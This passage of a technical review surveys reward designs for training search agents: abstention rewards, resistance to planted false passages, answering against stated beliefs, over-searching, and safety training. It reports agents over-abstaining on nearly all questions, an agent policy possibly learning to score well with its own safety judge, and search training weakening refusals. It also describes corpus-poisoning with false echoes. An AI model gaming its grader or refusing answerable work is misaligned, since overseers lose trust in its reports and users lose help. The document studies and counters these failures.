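Another way to discourage guessing is to give abstention a reward $r$. Answering then has the higher expected reward only when $p > r$, so a reward of 0.5 sets the same threshold as a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed abstention rewards with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three multi-hop question sets. When the model was trained without first being shown how to search, a reward of just 0.05 led it to abstain on 99.9% of questions.

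In theory, such a small reward should stop only the most hopeless guesses. It probably stopped more because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which also magnified ReSearch's small format reward. A single abstention among four wrong answers has the same advantage whether it earned 0.05 or 0.9. A model that can barely search produces many groups with no right answer, and in those groups abstaining is reinforced as strongly as a correct answer would be. Yang and colleagues prove that penalties for wrong answers have the same problem, because the size of the penalty cancels out in a group without a right answer. With a penalty of 0.1, ordinary GRPO made their model abstain on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps.

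Zhang and colleagues therefore developed abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL), in which the reward for abstaining depends on the question. They first measure how often a model trained without abstention answers each training question correctly. If that success rate is $p$, the basic reward for abstaining is

$$R_{\text{base}} = 1 - \max(p,\, 0.05)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$, which they call the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1. Lower values reduce the reward for abstaining and so encourage the model to keep trying:

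| Usual success rate on the question | Reward for abstaining, $\gamma = 1$ | Reward for abstaining, $\gamma = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

With $\gamma = 0.2$, a model with its usual 30% chance of success earns more by answering (0.30 on average) than by abstaining (0.21). With $\gamma = 1$, it earns more by abstaining. When a model's chance of success equals its usual rate, answering and abstaining earn the same at a rate of about 25% with $\gamma = 0.2$ and 50% with $\gamma = 1$.

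A second part of the reward depends on how the share of abstentions in each batch compares with the share that the success rates predict. The reward rises towards 1 if the model abstains too rarely and falls if it abstains too often, reaching −1 when every rollout abstains. Abstaining can therefore score lower than a wrong answer, which prevents the collapse that a fixed reward caused.

The next table shows average results for models that had first learned to search from 5,000 demonstrations. The figures for wrong answers can be calculated from the other two.

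| | No reward for abstaining | Fixed reward of 0.2 | AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 55.2% | 48.8% | 52.9% |
| Wrong answers | 43.6% | 27.3% | 27.9% |
| Abstentions | 1.2% | 23.9% | 19.2% |

AWA-RL cut wrong answers by 15.7 percentage points and right answers by 2.3, so it avoided almost seven errors for every right answer it lost. The model answered about 81% of questions, down from 99%. The fixed reward prevented about as many errors but lost nearly three times as many right answers.

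The reward for abstaining depends on how hard a question usually is, not directly on what the model has found this time. On a question that the model normally gets right 80% of the time, abstaining earns only about 0.04, so even when its searches fail, it does better to guess unless it is almost certain to be wrong. In *REIN*, which studies a reasoning model without search, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead use the model's current attempts, rewarding "I don't know" only if none of 16 attempts at the question is right.

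AWA-RL's abstentions also proved fragile. When Yang and colleagues tested the released model on questions with deleted evidence, it almost never abstained. On one test set, it used all four allowed searches and tried to run a fifth in about 60% of cases. Doubling the limit raised the abstention rate to only about 0.5%. The two teams used different questions and search settings, but if a model has learned when to abstain, its abstentions should not depend so heavily on these differences. A threshold outside the policy, like GopherCite's, would be easier to correct.

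### Trusting repetition

A model that answers as soon as it finds a plausible statement will do well on a clean copy of Wikipedia, where most statements are true. On the web, many pages may copy the same false claim while only one page holds the original evidence. EchoSpec provides a test of how search agents handle these copies, called echoes, and a method for training agents to look past them.

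Yang and colleagues took 1,114 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, each with a known passage that states the answer. For each question, a language model wrote short passages that asserted a plausible wrong answer without support. The researchers added one, three or eight of these to the Wikipedia corpus and left the real evidence in place. They also made true echoes by putting the right answer into the same text, so that the wording did not reveal which claims were false. The agents could search up to four times and received three passages per search.

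One question asks what year the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. The person is William Randolph Hearst and the year is 1887, but eight echoes give it as 1890. Search-R1 searched for Flannery, received three echoes and answered "1890". It never looked up Hearst, although the article with the right year was still in the corpus.

The main audit covered three sizes of Qwen2.5 and Search-R1. One echo overturned 29% to 48% of the answers that the agents had got right on the clean corpus, and eight echoes overturned 58% to 66%. Larger models were no more resistant. The 32-billion-parameter model had 63% of these answers overturned, compared with 61% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

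Repetition mattered much less once an agent had retrieved the real evidence. The table compares the untrained 7B model with the copy trained on exact match, using only the questions each model answered correctly on the clean corpus.

| | Untrained, one echo | Untrained, eight echoes | Exact match, one echo | Exact match, eight echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved the real evidence | 52.6% | 20.1% | 72.0% | 31.2% |
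| Answers overturned, evidence retrieved | 39.2% | 30.8% | 27.0% | 33.7% |
| Answers overturned, evidence not retrieved | 52.2% | 69.7% | 56.8% | 81.9% |

When the agents could see the evidence, eight echoes swayed them about as much as one. The echoes mainly kept the evidence out of view by taking the top places in the search results, and the agents stopped looking. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question on the clean corpus and about 1.9 with eight echoes, whether the echoes were true or false. It apparently stopped because a passage had stated an answer, even if nothing supported that answer.

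Yang and colleagues blame the training, because an exact-match reward on a clean corpus reinforces answering from the first passage that offers an answer, and no training question rewards looking further. But the evidence that this training made agents easier to mislead is mixed. With eight echoes, it raised the share of overturned answers from 58.8% to 67.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, but lowered it slightly for Llama-3.1-8B, from 70.0% to 66.7%. With a single echo, the trained Qwen model was harder to mislead than the untrained one. Untrained models already stop early and accept what they find, so the reward may not be the original cause of this behaviour, though it clearly fails to correct it.

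Making agents search more is not enough either. When the researchers forced Search-R1 to search at least three times and hid passages it had already seen, it retrieved the real evidence for 29.5% of all questions with eight echoes, up from 14.0%, but the echoes still overturned 55.5% of its answers. Some of the extra queries were about the false answer, and Search-R1 sometimes gave that answer even after retrieving the evidence. These results weaken the conclusion that agents judge evidence well once they have it. Agents that reach the evidence unprompted may be working on easier questions, or may already have been less likely to accept the echoes.

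### Training agents to look past the echoes

EchoSpec's training changes the corpus in five ways, each with a known correct response. Copying the real evidence, adding false echoes and adding true ones all leave the right answer unchanged. When the training edits the evidence to state a different answer, the model should give that answer. When it deletes the evidence, the model should abstain. Counting copies or recognising a style of writing does not help, because true and false echoes look alike.

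Untrained models rarely search past a page of echoes, so reinforcement learning has little of that behaviour to reward. The first stage therefore uses demonstrations. A 32-billion-parameter model attempts the altered questions with a hint that names the chain of articles leading to the answer. The software keeps rollouts in which the model finds the evidence and answers correctly, or abstains on a deleted question after at least three searches. It rejects any in which the model mentions the hint or searches for an article before a retrieved passage has named it. It then removes the hint from the remaining 3,582 rollouts, and the smaller model trains on them.

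The second stage is reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the evidence. For the question about Hearst, with the evidence in the corpus, the rewards are as follows:

| Response | Retrieved the article with the year? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1887 | Yes | 1 |
| 1887 | No | 0.25 |
| Abstains | Yes or no | 0 |
| 1890 | Yes or no | −0.1 |

If the software has deleted the evidence, abstaining earns 1 and any answer earns −0.1. The model also gets a bonus of 0.3 for retrieving the article with the answer, and up to 0.15 for retrieving the articles that lead to it. These bonuses are the same whether the model then answers or abstains, so they encourage searching without changing the threshold for guessing.

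For an answerable question, a penalty of 0.1 puts that threshold at 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, when the model has the evidence. Without the evidence, the reward for a right answer is only 0.25, so the threshold rises to 0.1/0.35, or about 29%. In training, the model also has to allow for the chance that the evidence has been deleted, which makes abstaining even more attractive. Yang and colleagues subtract the group's average reward but do not divide by the standard deviation, so that GRPO does not cancel the size of the penalty.

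These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Precision is the share of given answers that are right.

| | Untrained | Exact-match reward | EchoSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers overturned by one echo | 41.9% | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| Right answers overturned by eight echoes | 58.8% | 67.7% | 28.9% |
| Exact match with eight false echoes | 5.5% | 8.1% | 16.7% |
| Abstentions, evidence deleted | 49.2% | 1.4% | 37.6% |
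| Exact match, seven usual question sets | 28.8% | 36.5% | 34.9% |
| Precision, seven usual question sets | 41.1% | 37.2% | 47.1% |

The improvement carried over to two search engines that the model had not trained with, but less well to echoes written by a different language model. Eight echoes overturned 19.0% of answers when they came from the language model that wrote the training echoes, and 38.8% when they came from a different one.

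The demonstrations and the reinforcement learning were both necessary. Eight echoes overturned 47.2% of right answers with demonstrations alone and 69.4% with reinforcement learning alone. They overturned 51.5% when the 7B model produced its own demonstrations, so a large part of the gain depends on a stronger teacher. Without the penalty for wrong answers, the model resisted echoes just as well but abstained on only 20.6% of the questions with deleted evidence.

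The results for abstention are weaker. The trained Qwen model abstained on 37.6% of questions when the evidence was missing, but also on 27.8% when it was present. Llama-3.1-8B learned to distinguish the two cases better, abstaining on 52.5% and 25.0% respectively.

TrustRAG, a filter that groups similar passages and removes suspicious clusters, lowered the untrained model's rate of overturned answers to 22.8%, less than EchoSpec did. But it cannot supply evidence the agent never retrieved, and exact match with eight echoes rose only to 9.4%. Adding the filter to the EchoSpec model gave the best results, with 12.8% of answers overturned and an exact match of 19.0%.

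### Answering against a stated belief

An agent may also stop early even though its own words show that it does not yet know the answer. Sin, Feng and colleagues measured this in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (November 2026). Their agents were models that can read images, and they looked for hidden answers in visual puzzles and simulated kitchens rather than on the web. In the puzzles, the researchers could work out exactly which answers the evidence still allowed at each moment.

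In one puzzle, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent can lift cups one at a time before naming a cup as its answer. Before each action, it writes down which answers it still considers possible. Suppose it has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the cylinder, and writes "Possible: cups 2, 4". If it then names cup 4, its answer goes against its stated belief that the cylinder could also be under cup 2.

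The measure is how often the agent answers on turns when the evidence is insufficient and its own list still contains several answers. For untrained models, the rate ranged from 3% to 68%, depending on the model and the test, even though the prompt included an instruction to wait until the evidence identified the answer.

An outcome reward gives a lucky guess between cups 2 and 4 the same reward as a certain answer. Sin and colleagues replaced it with a reward for each action $u$:

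$$R = \log \pi^*(u \mid b)$$

Here the simulator calculates $b$, the exact probability of each possible answer given what the agent has seen. The teacher policy $\pi^*$ looks ahead from $b$ and usually gathers more evidence while several answers remain possible. When the cylinder could be under cup 2 or cup 4, lifting either cup earns about 0, while naming cup 4 earns −7.42, whether or not the cylinder is there. Once only one cup is possible, naming it is the best action, and another lift incurs only a small penalty. Training compares several actions sampled at the same point, so each action gets its own credit.

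After training, the agents answered against their stated beliefs on only 0.1% to 2.2% of the relevant turns. Across three models and three sets of tasks, accuracy rose by an average of 17.1 points. When training rewarded only correct answers, accuracy fell by 1.0 point with GRPO and 5.1 points with PPO.

The agents gathered more evidence before answering but did not become better at interpreting it. Their lists of possible answers were not consistently more accurate, and at a given level of evidence, their answers were right no more often. In one test, the researchers rewarded only the accuracy of the written list, not the action. That model did no better than an untrained one on the puzzles it had trained on, and worse on the others. Many answers still came too early, though their share fell from 76–87% to 44–46%.

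This reward cannot be used directly for web search, because no simulator can list every possible answer and calculate its probability after each page. EchoSpec's lower reward for answers without evidence is a rough substitute, but it requires knowing in advance which passage settles the question. Training in a simulator might still help, because the agents also improved on the kitchen tasks, which were not part of their training and for which the exact probabilities were unavailable. But nobody has shown that the habit carries over to reading web pages.

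### Searching too much

On clean corpora, outcome rewards can also teach an agent to search too much. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent with an ordinary outcome reward and found that by step 50 it searched in almost every rollout, even for facts it already knew. The share of searches it made after finding enough evidence also kept rising, to about 50%. Searching often helps and never lowers the reward, so the agent has no incentive to search less. The reward does not teach the agent to recognise when it has enough evidence, so it stops too early when a false passage looks like an answer and keeps searching when it already has the answer.

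The simplest remedy is a fixed penalty for each search. When Tang and colleagues tried it, accuracy was lower than with ordinary training, and training collapsed at around step 250 as the agent stopped making searches it needed. A fixed rule also goes out of date as the agent learns. The share of questions that the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

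SAAS therefore keeps testing whether the current model needs to search. For each question, it generates one group of rollouts with the search engine and another without it, and sorts the question by the results:

- If at least two rollouts without search are right, the question does not need a search.
- If none of those is right but at least one rollout with search is, the question needs a search.
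- Otherwise the case is unclear.

The reward is the word overlap ($F_1$) between the answer and the reference. If the answer is completely right, a search term is added:

$$R_{\text{search}} = \begin{cases} -\alpha N & \text{search not needed}\\ -\alpha \max(0,\, N - N_{\min}) & \text{search needed}\\ 0 & \text{unclear}\end{cases}$$

$N$ is the number of searches in the rollout, $N_{\min}$ is the smallest number in any successful rollout with search, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty for extra searches. Suppose no rollout can name the birthplace of the singer behind Curious without searching, and the successful rollouts use at least two searches, with some using exactly two. A correct rollout with two searches then earns 1, and one with three earns $1 - \alpha$.

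Training adds the search penalty only after accuracy has stopped improving. Many early searches are clumsy and bring no benefit, so a penalty from the start would give the agent a reason to avoid searching before it had learned how searching helps. Starting the penalty at once reduced the 3B model's average number of searches from 1.13 to 0.95, but also cut its accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%. Sorting the questions only once, with the original model, gave an accuracy of 42.8%.

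The next table compares SAAS with two other methods on the seven usual question sets, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. HiPRAG rewards individual search steps.

| | Accuracy | Searches per question | Searched although it knew the answer | Redundant searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 | 82.8% | 18.9% |
| HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 | 100.0% | 19.5% |
| SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% | 6.3% |

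SAAS used fewer than half as many searches as HiPRAG and lost about one point of accuracy. With the 3B model, it was more accurate than HiPRAG and used fewer searches.

SAAS may make it harder to teach an agent to check its answers. For example, it would penalise the third search in Search-R1's rollout about Curious if another rollout had succeeded with two. $N_{\min}$ can also come from a rollout that stopped early and guessed right. Tang and colleagues tested on ordinary Wikipedia, where an agent can usually trust the first clear answer. In a corpus where many documents repeat the same claim, a search that looks redundant may find the real evidence.

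### Harmful requests

Researchers have found that training a model to search can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. The exact-match reward measures only whether the model answers factual questions correctly, so it does nothing to preserve the safety behaviour the model learned earlier.

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, trained for usefulness and safety together. They mixed 79,168 ordinary questions with 12,204 harmful requests. Ordinary questions earn a reward for exact match, with a small deduction for bad formatting. For a harmful request, a correctly formatted rollout with queries $q_1, q_2, \dots$ earns

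$$r_{\text{safety}} = 0.5\Big[s + 0.01 \sum_{t} 0.9^{\,t-1}\, v(q_t)\Big]$$

The score $s$ is for the final response, which a language model judges as safe or unsafe. An unsafe response scores −1.5, and a safe one scores from 1 to 4 depending on how helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but not very helpful, so explaining the risks or suggesting a lawful alternative can score higher. The second term is for the queries. A safe query has $v = 1$ and an unsafe one has $v = -3.5$, and later queries count slightly less.

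A safe response with a helpfulness score of 3 after one safe query earns 0.5 × (3 + 0.01), about 1.5. An unsafe response after one unsafe query earns 0.5 × (−1.5 − 0.035), about −0.77. The query terms (0.01 and −0.035) are tiny in comparison, but each arrives at the end of its query, so PPO can connect it with the words in that query.

The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded harmfully to three sets of harmful requests, along with its exact match score on HotpotQA. All three trained versions used PPO.

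| | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search agent before training | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 28.1% |
| Trained for correct answers only | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 38.3% |
| SafeSearch | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 39.8% |
| SafeSearch without the query term | 8.9% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 37.7% |

SafeSearch made the agent much safer with no apparent loss of accuracy. Part of its success on WildTeaming may be because the harmful requests used in training came from the same collection. The 3B model improved less, and 48.9% of its responses on WildTeaming were still harmful. Rewarding safety without helpfulness also kept harmful responses rare, but the safe ones became less useful, and the average helpfulness score on RRB fell from 2.69 to 1.81.

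The algorithm also matters. When Zhan and colleagues trained for correct answers with GRPO instead of PPO, the agent gave harmful responses less often than it had before training. They used a stronger KL penalty for GRPO, which may have preserved more of the model's earlier behaviour.

Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COMPASS*, supervise every kind of step, including reasoning and the use of retrieved text. In rollouts that become unsafe, their software finds the first risky step, some of the steps that follow from it, and the final response. At each of these points, the model writes a safer alternative. Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of choices without a separate reward model. For a safe step $y^+$ and a risky step $y^-$ at the same point $s$, the loss is

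$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid s)}\right)$$

This loss has the same form as the one for WebGPT's reward model, but it uses the change in each step's probability instead of a score. The loss falls as the safe step becomes more likely relative to the risky one. Because both steps follow the same history, the correction applies to the point where the rollout went wrong.

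COMPASS used 8,000 ordinary questions and 2,000 harmful requests, about a ninth of SafeSearch's data. Shen and colleagues compared the methods on the same three sets of harmful requests and on three question sets:

| | Harmful responses, Qwen2.5-7B | Exact match, Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful responses, Llama-3.1-8B | Exact match, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 57.8% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 31.1% |
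| SafeSearch | 20.0% | 33.1% | 24.8% | 31.2% |
| COMPASS | 18.0% | 35.3% | 14.6% | 34.1% |

With Llama, COMPASS was clearly safer than SafeSearch. With Qwen, it was only slightly safer, and its lead in exact match comes almost entirely from the small Bamboogle set.

The 20.0% for SafeSearch is far above the average of about 1.4% in its own paper. Shen and colleagues used a stricter judge, GPT-4o-mini, but its rates for the untrained Qwen model without search are only about 6 to 12 points higher than those in the SafeSearch paper. SafeSearch appears to have used the same judge, GPT-OSS-20B, for training and for its original tests, so the policy may have learned to score well with that judge in particular, as policies trained on rubrics do. Differences in how the two teams trained and ran the agent could also explain part of the gap.
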